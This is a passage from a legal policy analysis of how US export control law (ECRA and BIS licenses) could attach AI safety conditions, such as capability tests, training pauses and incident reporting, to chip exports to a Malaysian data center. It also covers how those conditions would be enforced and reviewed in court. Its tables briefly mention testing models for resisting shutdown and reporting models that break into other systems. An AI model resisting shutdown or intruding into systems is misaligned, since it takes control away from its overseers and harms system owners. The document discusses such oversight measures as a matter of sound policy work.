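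A better argument for BIS is that it could approve fewer chips for the operator. About 8,000 H200s would need a year to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so BIS could slow the operator down by approving 8,000 and refusing 42,000. If it has a lawful reason to do that, a training limit is the milder measure, because the operator gets all 50,000 chips and can use them for smaller runs and for serving customers. But the argument fails if BIS's only concern is diversion and the operator's security is good.

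The objection has little force against the checkpoint in the sample clause, which stops training only if the developer hasn't completed the tests or the tests find a danger that ECRA covers. The 30-day notice is also defensible if BIS uses the time to check the developer's security. A permanent cap on a friendly civilian company's training runs probably goes further than necessary unless BIS can explain why testing would come too late.

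An outright cap is much easier to justify in a license under section 744.24. Suppose the Malaysian operator asks to rent 5,000 H200s to a Chinese company, which could use them to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 months. BIS could refuse, because its stated aim is to keep such companies from training advanced models on American chips. It could instead approve the rental on the condition that no model is trained with more than 10^25 operations in total, which would directly serve that aim.

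## Binding foreign recipients and punishing a breach

A training limit or a testing duty is only useful if BIS can enforce it. BIS has legal authority to penalize any company that handles the chips, American or foreign. In practice, it has strong leverage over the exporter and over an operator that wants more chips, but little over a developer that rents chips for a single training run and leaves with the model. BIS's best protection is to have the chips delivered in stages, because it can stop the next shipment without help from a foreign court.

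### From the exporter to the developer

The checkpoint in the sample training clause stops a model's training at 10^26 operations until the model passes tests for weapons and cyberattack abilities. Suppose the chips go from a US exporter through a server maker to the Malaysian operator, which rents them to a cloud tenant. The tenant uses them to train a model that another company designed and will own.

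| Party | What binds it | Where its duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| US exporter | The license it holds | Mostly at delivery, unless it learns of a breach |
| Server maker | The license, if it names the server maker | Mostly at delivery, unless it learns of a breach |
| Data center operator | The license, its signed undertaking and US control over the chips | When it no longer has the chips, or they no longer need a license |
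| Cloud tenant | Its contract with the operator, and a ban on knowingly using chips involved in a violation | When it moves the model to other hardware |
| Separate model developer | Its contract with the tenant, and a ban on false statements to BIS | Almost at once, since it holds no chips |

The exporter and the server maker can do little about the checkpoint beyond passing on the terms and shipping to the right place. Avellar and Grunewald note that chip designers and server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless they know the distributor intends to divert them.

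The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. 4819, forbids anyone to "refrain from engaging in any conduct required" by a license, so the operator itself would violate the law by skipping a required test. An operator that signed an undertaking to test models would also have to tell BIS if it stopped testing, just as a validated end user would.

The chips remain subject to US export controls wherever they go, so the operator needs permission to sell them to another Malaysian company. But the checkpoint doesn't automatically carry over to the buyer, so the license should forbid resale unless the buyer signs the same undertaking.

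### Why the tenant is hardest to reach

The tenant that rents computing time on the chips does what BIS is worried about, but the license may not name it. It never takes delivery of a chip, and its offices may be in a third country. Refusing to sell it chips may not hurt it, because it doesn't buy any. It can also finish a large training run in two months, copy the weights to servers elsewhere and end its contract with the data center operator. BIS isn't a party to that contract and can't sue under it. The operator can sue but may prefer to keep a paying customer, so the license has to require the operator to cut off a tenant that breaks the rules.

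BIS has one direct claim against a cloud tenant, under section 4819(a)(2)(E), which forbids anyone to "use" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A tenant that knows about the checkpoint and trains past it arguably violates this provision. No published BIS case seems to have tested this argument against a cloud tenant.

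The closest example is BIS's case against Nordic Maritime of Singapore. According to Crowell & Moring's *Recent BIS $31 Million Civil Penalty Against a Singapore Company Reminds Companies* (2020), Nordic chartered a vessel on which a previous operator had installed American seabed survey equipment under a BIS reexport license, then used the equipment in Iranian waters. The license belonged to another company, but that company's lawyers had warned Nordic in April 2012 that such use would breach it, and Nordic had a copy by the end of June, according to the Federal Register (2020). BIS imposed a penalty of $31,425,760 and denied Nordic export privileges for 15 years.

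The case helps BIS because Nordic had never applied for the license, but it is an imperfect precedent for a safety condition. Nordic had the equipment on its own chartered ship, took it to a country under a US embargo, and made false statements to investigators, none of which a tenant in Kuala Lumpur does by training a model too long.

Following the model of the warning letter, the operator should give every large tenant the relevant license terms and have it sign a statement, addressed to BIS, that it has read them and will comply. The tenant would then find it hard to deny that it knew the terms. The statement would also be subject to section 4819(a)(2)(F), which forbids false statements to the government, even "indirectly through any other person". That provision is also BIS's best legal basis for acting against a separate developer. If the developer signs a false summary of its test results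 and the operator sends it to BIS as the license requires, the developer, even if it never handled a chip, has arguably broken US law.

### The penalties

A willful violation of ECRA, the EAR or a license is a crime. The fine is up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can't bring these charges itself, so the Justice Department has to indict the accused and, if they are abroad, have them arrested and extradited. Countries usually extradite only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and failing to test an AI model on time is unlikely to be a crime in Malaysia.

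Civil penalties don't require willfulness. For each violation, BIS can impose a penalty of up to a fixed amount or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $300,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). The 2025 figure still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

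For a chip order, the maximum based on the transaction's value is far larger than the fixed one. At $30,000 a chip, the Malaysian operator's purchase is worth $1.5 billion, so twice its value is $3 billion. The fixed maximum is about the price of twelve chips. If the operator sends an incident report late, BIS could argue that the chip sale is "the transaction that is the basis of the violation". The operator would answer that a late report involves no transaction, so only the fixed maximum applies. The operator has the better argument in that case, but BIS would have the better one if the operator used the chips in a way the license forbids.

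The Bureau of Industry and Security must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Under its penalty guidelines, the enforcement office can instead send a warning letter when a violation may have occurred but doesn't deserve a fine. That would suit an operator that delivered a test summary a week late.

### Liability without knowledge

A company can owe a civil penalty for helping with a violation it knew nothing about. In 2017 BIS charged FedEx with 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Entity List. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched a listed name. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, after paying $370,000 in 2011 over six earlier charges. It then sued, arguing that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it.

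The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022). It reasoned that Congress required willfulness for crimes and knowledge or intent for some civil violations, but mentioned no mental state for civil liability for causing, aiding or abetting a violation. Congress also let Commerce consider a violator's culpability when setting the penalty. BIS can therefore treat an innocent mistake as a violation and then impose a small fine or none. The court asked only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded the statute, so it didn't decide whether Commerce's reading was the best one.

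The ruling probably doesn't make an exporter liable for every breach in the data center. FedEx carried the packages that BIS said were illegal, while an exporter that lawfully delivered chips a year before a tenant misused them helped much less directly.

The operator is more exposed, because the sample training clause says that neither it nor a customer may train a model past the checkpoint. If a tenant lied about its training total, the operator could be in breach without knowing it. Some operators would respond by refusing large tenants altogether. The drafter should add a sentence to prevent this:

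> The Recipient does not breach paragraph 4 if it relied in good faith on a customer's signed statement and stopped the customer's training within 24 hours of learning that the statement was false.

The customer would still be liable for the lie.

### A fine for inspections that nobody carried out

BIS has punished a company for failing to do something that a license required. Western Geophysical, of Houston, held three licenses for seismic streamers that it leased to Chinese operators. Ships tow these cables to map the seabed. The licenses originally required round-the-clock supervision whenever the equipment was in China but not in use at sea. A later modification let Western keep the equipment in a locked container if a national of one of 17 specified countries inspected it every week.

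According to the charging letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Western failed to carry out adequate inspections for 26 weeks in 2000. BIS counted each week under each license as a violation, for a total of 78, and charged Western a second time for each one because it had stored the equipment while knowing of the breach. Western agreed to pay $1,965,600, or $12,600 for each of the 156 charges, according to BIS's enforcement guide, *Don't Let This Happen to You* (2008). A successor company, WesternGeco, took over the equipment in December 2000, failed to meet the same conditions and agreed to pay $925,000.

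This is a good precedent for enforcing a testing or reporting duty, since BIS punished inaction and counted every missed week. At today's fixed maximum, 156 charges could cost about $58 million. But Western and WesternGeco were American companies responsible for the licenses, not foreign recipients. They settled in September 2006, nearly six years after the missed inspections, which is long enough for a tenant to train several generations of models.

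### Cutting off supply

A Malaysian company with no American assets could ignore a fine, so BIS makes access to American goods depend on payment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$25,000 Penalty for Export Violations* (2024) describes a settlement with a company in the United Arab Emirates that had bought nickel powder. The company had stated on a license application that it would make seals for distribution in the Emirates, but its director told officials checking the shipment that it had intended to export them to a customer in Azerbaijan. BIS fined the company $25,000, suspended half, and could deny its export privileges for two years if it didn't pay the rest.

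A denial order generally bars a company from taking part in transactions in items subject to the EAR, and anyone else who supplies the company in violation of the order breaks the law. BIS can also quickly issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation. After an Entity List designation, by contrast, suppliers may still apply for licenses, but they rarely get them. According to the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, BIS granted only 16 new licenses for listed companies from the second through the fourth quarter of 2025.

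Denial orders and placement on the Entity List are too severe for a late report. They are more appropriate for an operator that hides a dangerous test result or refuses inspections. Neither is enough by itself against a tenant that only rents computing power, so the license should also forbid the operator to serve companies subject to either measure.

BIS can also suspend or revoke the license, which stops any chips that haven't shipped. The license should state that the duties attached to delivered chips continue afterwards. Otherwise, the operator could argue that the revocation released it from the checkpoint.

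### What BIS can withhold after delivery

BIS can't recall 50,000 chips from Malaysia. It may seize items involved in a violation, and a US court can order a convicted company to forfeit them, but someone in Malaysia would have to hand them over.

Withholding spare parts would put little pressure on the Malaysian operator. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the operator would lose about 225 of its 50,000 chips in the first year and still have more than 98 percent of them after three years. Parts such as network switches and cooling pumps might matter more, but the operator can buy many of those elsewhere.

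Software and technical support are more useful to withhold. A large cluster needs driver updates, security fixes and engineers who can diagnose faults, and new models often depend on new software. Much of this normally needs no license for Malaysia, but under 50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(15), BIS can notify an individual supplier in writing that it now needs one.

The knowledge rule that applies to tenants could make this pressure much stronger. Section 4819(a)(2)(E) also forbids anyone who knows of a violation connected with an item to finance or "otherwise service" that item without BIS authorization. If BIS told Nvidia, the server maker and the operator's bank about a serious breach, each would risk a penalty by continuing to support those chips.

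Read literally, that rule could make every use of the chips unlawful after one late report. The license should therefore authorize the operator to keep using them while it corrects a breach it has reported.

The operator's need for future chips gives BIS the most leverage. An operator that rents out computing power has to keep buying newer chips, or its customers will leave. This leverage disappears if the operator plans no further purchases or can switch to Chinese chips.

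### One delivery or several

If the exporter delivers all 50,000 H200s at once, the operator can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier. BIS might not have finished its first inspection by then.

Suppose the exporter instead delivers five lots of 10,000 chips, at least 90 days apart. Even if the operator used every chip for one run from the day it arrived, the run would take about 187 days. BIS could check the operator's conduct twice in that time, before the second and third lots. If BIS stopped deliveries after the first lot, the run would take about 292 days, and the operator would go without 40,000 chips worth $1.2 billion. The threat of losing these deliveries is a stronger incentive than a fine of $374,474, and BIS enforces it through an exporter it can easily reach.

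The operator would pay for this arrangement with empty halls and slower income. Its lenders might charge more if an official could halt the project at any time. BIS can reduce that risk by committing itself to a deadline and to reasons that the license already lists:

> (1) The exporter shall deliver the chips in five lots of 10,000, at least 90 days apart. (2) Before each lot after the first, the Recipient shall certify to BIS that it has complied with this license and provide the records that show it. (3) BIS will release the lot within 20 business days of receiving the certification, unless BIS tells the Recipient in writing which condition the Recipient has breached and how to correct the breach. (4) The Recipient's duties continue for all delivered chips if BIS withholds a lot or suspends or revokes this license. (5) While the Recipient corrects a breach it has reported, it may keep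 using delivered chips, and others may service them, unless BIS orders otherwise in writing.

Staged deliveries work best for a new site, where the operator can install only part of the order at a time anyway. But once the last lot arrives, BIS has no further lot to withhold. BIS could link the final certification to the operator's next application, so that an operator with a good record would get a faster review.

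### What BIS can check abroad

BIS usually relies on end-use checks, which are visits before it issues a license or after the goods arrive to confirm who the recipient is and what the goods are for. 50 U.S.C. § 4820(a) authorizes these visits and lets BIS demand records and issue subpoenas. It allows investigations abroad only "consistent with applicable law", so inspections need the consent of both the operator and Malaysia's government, as they do in the VEU program. If either refuses, BIS can stop shipments. A subpoena is weaker because an American court has little power over a company with no presence in the United States.

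BIS also has few people for this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and the one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor methods that private auditors or the companies themselves can carry out. For methods that BIS could put in place within about a year, they rated how reliably each would detect an export violation. The last column describes what each would reveal about an AI safety condition.

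| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Use for a safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | Already in use | High | Confirms that the chips are there and working, and lets inspectors read test records |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Needs some adaptation | Medium | Shows much the same, but staff can stage it |
| Timing a chip's response to a trusted server | New | High | Shows only where the chip is |
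| Audit of each customer's computing time | New | Medium | Shows whether a customer could have reached a training limit |

Response timing is cheap for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, but Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips, so an H200 license shouldn't depend on it being available. Video can be faked, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data center. An auditor can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

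None of these methods shows whether someone tested a model honestly. To check that, BIS needs the evaluator's detailed records and a way to repeat the test. The license should require the operator to serve only developers that keep a copy of each tested model for a year and let a second evaluator test it on request. The developer could keep the copy on its own servers, so neither BIS nor the operator would have to hold the weights.

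### The sovereignty objection

Malaysia could reasonably object that the United States is regulating a Malaysian company's conduct in Malaysia, for the benefit of customers who may also be Malaysian. If Malaysia wants AI developers to test their models, its parliament can require it. An American license condition would impose the same duty without a vote by Malaysian lawmakers, and American officials would judge compliance. Other countries could copy the method. China, for example, could require buyers of its rare earths to report on their factories.

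US agencies reply that "the law follows the goods", a phrase Avellar and Grunewald quote. ECRA supports that reply in an American court, because Congress expressly authorized conditions on foreign persons, but the reply carries less weight in Malaysia. International law lets a country regulate foreigners abroad to protect its security. That principle justifies a ban on using the chips for weapons much better than it justifies a test of whether a model resists being shut down.

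BIS can also argue that the operator accepted the terms. This is a good argument against the operator as long as the condition is within BIS's powers, though it is less persuasive if no other supplier offers comparable chips. It does not work against Malaysia's government or a tenant that has signed nothing.

Only an agreement between the two governments can settle Malaysia's objection. ECRA already directs the President to seek other governments' cooperation on consistent controls. If Malaysia put an equivalent testing duty into its own law, BIS could accept a certificate from the Malaysian regulator in place of an American inspection. Unlike BIS, the regulator could also order a tenant in Kuala Lumpur to stop a training run.

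## How courts would review a challenged condition

Until Malaysia has such a law, an operator that objects to an American testing duty can obey it, turn down the license or sue. A lawsuit would probably fail, even if the operator's reading of the statute were better than BIS's, because Congress has barred the ordinary kind of legal challenge to export control decisions. In the kind that remains, courts correct only plain violations of a clear statutory command.

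A condition can therefore survive in court even if ECRA, on its best reading, does not allow it. Officials who draft licenses should still care about the best reading, because they have to obey the statute whether or not anyone can sue them.

### Who could sue

According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, a challenger needs a court with jurisdiction, a cause of action (a legal basis for the claim) and a live dispute. The challenger must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that the condition causes and that a ruling could remedy.

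The Malaysian operator can easily show an injury, because testing costs money and delays products. Its nationality doesn't rule out a statutory claim, since the D.C. Circuit considered a claim under ECRA by Changji Esquel, which runs a mill in China. The American exporter can sue if it loses a sale because of the condition. A cloud customer that has to stop a training run at the checkpoint is also directly injured. Dong points out that the Supreme Court has let even the customers of a taxed supplier challenge the tax.

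A rival cloud company can't claim harm from the testing condition, because it gains when the operator has to test its models. It could claim harm from the license itself, which gives the operator 50,000 chips. Writing about the payments on sales to China, Dong argues that anyone harmed by a license can trace that harm to an unlawful condition if the government would not have granted the license without it. On that theory, a rival could challenge the testing requirement in order to void the license.

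By the same reasoning, an operator that wins its challenge could lose its license. If BIS recorded that it would have refused the license without the test, a court that struck down the test might send the whole license back to BIS, which could then refuse it. The operator would still have standing, because courts usually let a plaintiff sue for a fresh decision even if the agency might lawfully reach the same result, but it might prefer to keep the license with the test. The license should state which conditions BIS considers essential to its approval, so that a court doesn't have to guess.

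License holders also hesitate to sue an agency whose approval they will soon need again. Companies that BIS accuses of violations often settle, which can prevent a later lawsuit. According to Millett, FedEx gave up any right to court review in both of its settlements. It still sued about a year after the second one, over how Commerce interpreted the rule on aiding violations. But FedEx delivers about 15 million packages a day, and its business depends much less on the next license than a chip exporter's does.

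BIS should therefore expect a challenge from someone who holds no license, such as an American developer that rents the Malaysian chips. The developer loses time to the testing duty, has no license application for BIS to delay, and has constitutional rights that the operator lacks. A trade association could also sue on behalf of its members, but it would have to show that at least one of them has standing.

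The operator should appeal within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it sues. *15 CFR Part 756* covers such appeals. Lipshutz (2026), in *Bypassing Agency Adjudication*, explains that when companies sued before an agency had finished its work, courts traditionally stepped in only if the action was clearly unlawful and the agency's own remedy was inadequate. Modern courts have added further limits on when a company can sue. A suit over a condition that BIS has only proposed would probably come too early.

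### The review that Congress left

Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised" under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that sets general rules for federal agencies. The exemption covers the duty to take public comments and sections 701 to 706, which usually let people ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as unlawful or arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that the 1979 Act had nearly the same exemption.

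Section 4821(a) has two exceptions, for the formal hearing before a civil penalty and for the rules against joining foreign boycotts. Neither helps a company that objects to a license condition. The operator therefore can't argue that BIS chose 10^26 operations arbitrarily, ignored evidence or failed to give reasons. It can only claim that BIS acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its powers. Under the test that Katsas applied in *Changji Esquel*, the operator must show three things:

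1. Congress has not expressly barred all court review.
2. No other procedure exists for reviewing the claim.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

The government did not contest the first two in the FedEx appeal, so a case about a license condition would probably depend on the third. The leading example of a violation is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had forbidden the National Labor Relations Board to put professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board did so without a vote, and the Supreme Court held that a court could set the decision aside.

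An ordinary mistake in reading a statute is not enough to win an ultra vires claim. The D.C. Circuit has called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. FedEx argued for an easier test because ECRA removes only APA review, not every kind of review. Judge Millett rejected this because an easier test would in effect have allowed the APA lawsuit that Congress had prohibited.

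In a friend-of-the-court brief in another case, the ACLU of DC (2026) argues that the strict test applies only if a statute limits court review, and that otherwise a court should simply ask whether the law authorized the action. That argument alone would not be enough for the operator, because ECRA limits review. The operator would also have to revive FedEx's argument that removing only APA review doesn't count as a limit.

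An American exporter could try another court, since companies can usually sue the federal government in their home district and the D.C. Circuit's rulings don't bind judges in California. But the Supreme Court's rulings bind every federal court, and in *NRC v. Texas*, a 2025 decision about a license to store nuclear waste, it warned that ultra vires review could easily circumvent the limits that Congress puts on lawsuits. It called the *Kyne* exception "a narrow one". *Sustainability Inst. v. Trump* is a recent example of how hard these claims are to sustain. A district court had ordered the government to restore access to grants, partly on ultra vires grounds, and the Fourth Circuit threw out its orders.

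The strict test is even harder to meet in export cases because, as Katsas wrote, courts owe the executive "substantial deference" on foreign affairs and national security.

He also doubted that ultra vires review applies when an agency breaches its own regulations. Courts assume Congress wants them to enforce the limits it has set, but that assumption doesn't naturally extend to rules an agency wrote for itself. If BIS skipped a step in its licensing procedure, or added a testing requirement to a VEU letter without a supporting rule, the operator would probably have no remedy in court.

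ECRA contains few prohibitions specific enough to support a claim. Dong argues that the ban on license fees is specific enough, and that this distinguishes a suit over the payments from the FedEx and *Changji Esquel* cases. The ban on regulating informational materials is also specific enough, at least in a clear case, such as an order not to export a published essay. ECRA also allows controls "only to the extent necessary". Those words are mandatory, but applying them takes judgment, which courts mostly leave to the executive when national security is involved.

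A challenger would have a better chance against a condition that required testing chatbots for bad medical advice. Congress allowed the use of ECRA's powers "only" to further the objectives it listed, and none of them covers such testing. BIS would still answer that this provision is a general statement of policy, not a specific prohibition.

### Loper Bright and the best reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Federal courts had cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times, according to Moloney. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves.

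*Loper Bright* rests mainly on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to decide questions of law. ECRA exempts BIS from that section, so *Loper Bright* does not directly govern a suit against a license condition.

A challenger could reply that the Constitution also makes interpreting the law a job for judges. It could add that the D.C. Circuit's description of ultra vires review as more deferential than *Chevron* means little now that *Chevron* has been overruled. These arguments will probably fail because the strict test comes from *Kyne*, which predates *Chevron* by 26 years, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed the test a year after *Loper Bright*.

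*Loper Bright* matters more for how courts interpret ECRA. Before that 2024 decision, BIS's lawyers could argue that "conditions" is a broad word and that BIS had read it reasonably. Now they need to show that the best reading of the text, in context, covers the condition. Congress can still give an agency discretion, as it did when it let the Secretary impose conditions, but a court decides where that discretion ends.

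Judges may also give weight to an agency's long and consistent practice. BIS can cite the 1996 safeguards as past practice for reporting duties and limits on computing time, but it has no such history of requiring tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

A criminal case could force a judge to find the best reading of the statute. If the Justice Department prosecuted a cloud customer for willfully breaking a condition, the customer could argue that the condition was never valid. The ultra vires test limits when courts may stop an agency, so it would be a poor fit when the government asks a court to punish someone. Prosecutors could argue that a licensee can't later challenge terms it accepted, but the customer never accepted a license.

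### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine helps challengers because it requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In the leading recent case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had used the act to impose tariffs on goods from all trading partners.

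Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson agreed with him that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that relied on the major questions doctrine. In that part, Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the half century since it was enacted, and that the stakes were far larger than in earlier cases. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

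The justices also disagreed about how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Roberts refused to make an exception for tariffs, because the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, but he did not decide how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch wrote that it may have less force where the president and Congress share authority. Kavanaugh would not apply it to foreign affairs statutes at all. He called the question open, since by his count at most three justices would apply the doctrine to such statutes, the three dissenters would not, and the other three don't recognize the doctrine.

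Export controls are a hard case under Gorsuch's approach. The Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, and Gorsuch quotes a scholar's view that the president has no independent power to regulate it. But the president commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy, and export controls on chips with military uses affect both. A test of weapons knowledge has a strong connection to those presidential powers, while a rule about how civilian chatbots behave has a weak one.

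Gorsuch also discusses *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Court upheld a ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay during their war. He emphasizes that Congress had delegated power over only one class of goods and two countries, and only if the president found that a ban might help restore peace. ECRA delegates far more power.

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both use four factors to decide whether Congress has clearly authorized a major action. The table applies them to a testing duty in the Malaysian license and to the same duty for advanced chips everywhere.

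| Factor | One license | A worldwide scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Is the power new? | Partly, though Commerce could already require checks on programs in 1996 | Yes, since no agency has used export law to supervise AI development around the world |
| How has the agency read the statute before? | BIS has long attached duties for foreign buyers, but no known license requires such tests | The AI Diffusion Rule covered chips worldwide but required no safety tests |
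| Does the action match the agency's expertise? | Yes for weapons, less for loss of control | Much less, because BIS would be setting general rules for AI models |
| Is the text clear? | Fairly, because Congress authorized "conditions" on "foreign persons" | Less so, because one general word would have to support a whole regulatory program |

The major questions doctrine probably doesn't apply to a condition on one license. The Malaysian order is worth $1.5 billion, and testing would cost a small part of that. Roberts's examples of earlier major cases include a ban on evictions that involved nearly $50 billion and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

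A worldwide scheme is much more vulnerable. If BIS required a license for advanced chips everywhere and attached the same tests and training limits to each license, it would largely decide which big AI models foreign companies could build with American chips. BIS could argue that Congress explicitly authorized both licensing and conditions, and that using a power often doesn't change its nature. Opponents would answer that Congress never chose the Commerce Department to regulate AI. They have the better argument, because the scheme's political importance would go far beyond its cost.

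Opponents could also cite AI safety bills that Congress had declined to pass. In *Changji Esquel* the court gave no weight to a pending bill when it interpreted ECRA. But Kavanaugh notes that in major questions cases the Supreme Court has been more skeptical of an agency's claim to a power when Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to grant it.

Safety conditions on licenses under the November 2026 rule would be broader than a condition on one license but narrower than a worldwide scheme, because chip exports to many countries ordinarily need no license. The rule's exemption for American companies also reduces the effect on American business, which weakens a major questions challenge.

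Even a good major questions argument may not fit into ultra vires review. The major questions doctrine requires Congress to have clearly authorized the condition, while under ultra vires review the condition stands unless Congress clearly forbade it. ECRA doesn't mention model tests, so the choice between these rules could decide the case. *Learning Resources* doesn't settle which rule applies, because importers had a regular route through the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over tariff suits. A court in Washington would probably follow the FedEx and *Changji Esquel* decisions unless the scheme were very large.

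The six justices in the majority also rejected the government's argument that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them. Roberts replied that tariffs differ from the other powers in IEEPA "in kind, not degree". BIS might want to argue similarly that its power to refuse a license includes the milder power to set conditions on it. The operator could reply that a testing duty differs in kind from a refusal, because a refusal only denies the operator chips, while the duty governs its work. BIS has a good answer, since Congress put the word "conditions" into ECRA but never mentioned tariffs in IEEPA, so BIS should rely on that word and not on its power to refuse the license.

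### Constitutional claims

Constitutional claims against BIS remain possible because ECRA doesn't bar them. Dong cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the agency's director.

A challenger can't simply relabel a statutory claim as a constitutional one. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit has read *Dalton* so broadly that a post on the law blog Notice & Comment calls for the court to clarify what path remains for such claims. Another post on the same blog describes a spending case in which the D.C. Circuit held that a statute ruling out an APA claim could not support an ultra vires claim either. The government might cite that ruling against the operator, but the same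 court had considered ultra vires claims under ECRA in 2022.

The Malaysian operator's biggest problem is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that this violated the free speech rights of American groups. In 2020 it held that their legally separate foreign affiliates could not make the same claim, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian company with no American operations is in the same position, and a Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company probably is too.

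**Compelled speech.** An American developer that rents the chips has First Amendment rights and could object to signing a summary of its test results. Courts usually allow the government to require factual statements from businesses, especially about their products, but are more skeptical of requirements that a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. BIS should therefore ask for test scores and facts about incidents, not for the developer's view of whether its model is safe.

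A condition that bans publishing a model would be riskier because it might restrict protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to call speech, because people can't read them as programmers read code. A limit on how long the licensed chips may train a model would be less of a problem because it restricts the use of a machine, whatever the model's output.

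**Unconstitutional conditions.** The government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse to give. In the 2013 HIV decision, the Court distinguished conditions that define what a government program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. By the same reasoning, BIS has a good case for requiring an American developer to report on models that use the licensed chips, but would have a much weaker one for requiring statements about everything else the developer builds.

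**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment protects people from losing liberty or property without fair procedures. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that foreign groups with no property or presence in the United States could not claim this protection. An American exporter can, but it has no property right in a license that BIS may lawfully refuse. It would also struggle to argue that the condition is unreasonable. When FedEx argued that holding it liable for violations it didn't know about denied it due process, the district court asked only whether the rule had a rational basis and dismissed the claim. FedEx did not appeal the dismissal of that claim.

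A challenge to vague wording is more realistic once BIS tries to punish someone. A company must have fair notice of what the law requires, which is another reason to attach a dated testing protocol to the license instead of requiring "adequate" testing.

### The three AI safety conditions in court

The table lists separately what a court would do and what ECRA allows on its best reading, assuming the condition is in one license for a foreign operator.

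| Condition | Would a court strike it down? | Does the statute, best read, allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack tests before outsiders can use a model on the licensed chips | Very unlikely | Probably |
| Tests of whether a model resists shutdown, with no declared foreign policy on loss of control | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Reports of missing or misused chips | Almost certainly not | Yes |
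| Reports of a model breaking into other systems | Very unlikely | Probably, if BIS needs them for its licensing decisions |
| A pause in training at 10^26 operations until the model passes the tests | Very unlikely | Probably |
| A permanent training cap for a civilian company in a friendly country | Unlikely | Probably not, unless testing would come too late |
| Tests of models that never use the licensed chips | Possible, but still unlikely | No |

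BIS can best protect a safety evaluation condition in court by leaving out terms that Congress specifically banned, such as a testing fee charged before BIS considers the application. A court could strike down the fee without ruling on the tests, so the license should keep the two separate.

A reporting duty is more likely to fail because BIS didn't follow the Paperwork Reduction Act than because BIS lacked the authority to impose it. If BIS's questions lack a required OMB control number, the Act gives a company that ignores them a complete defense against a penalty for not answering. The company doesn't have to bring an ultra vires claim or wait for a court to interpret ECRA.

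A training limit is legally safest as a term of a single license and most vulnerable to challenge as a worldwide rule. A cap on every large training run on American chips abroad would stop products as well as delay them, and it could bind American developers that rent those chips. Those developers could sue without putting a license of their own at risk, and they could ask the court to require clear authorization from Congress for the cap. If the court imposed that requirement, BIS would probably lose.

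## What new legislation would add

Congress could give BIS the clear authorization that a worldwide training cap would probably need. Most conditions in a single license could survive in court without it, but a new statute could still fix five weaknesses in the present law:

- ECRA's purposes do not mention AI safety, so a test for loss of control depends on a foreign policy that the government has not declared.
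- BIS controls chips, not computing power sold as a service, so it has no direct way to license the cloud customer that trains a model.
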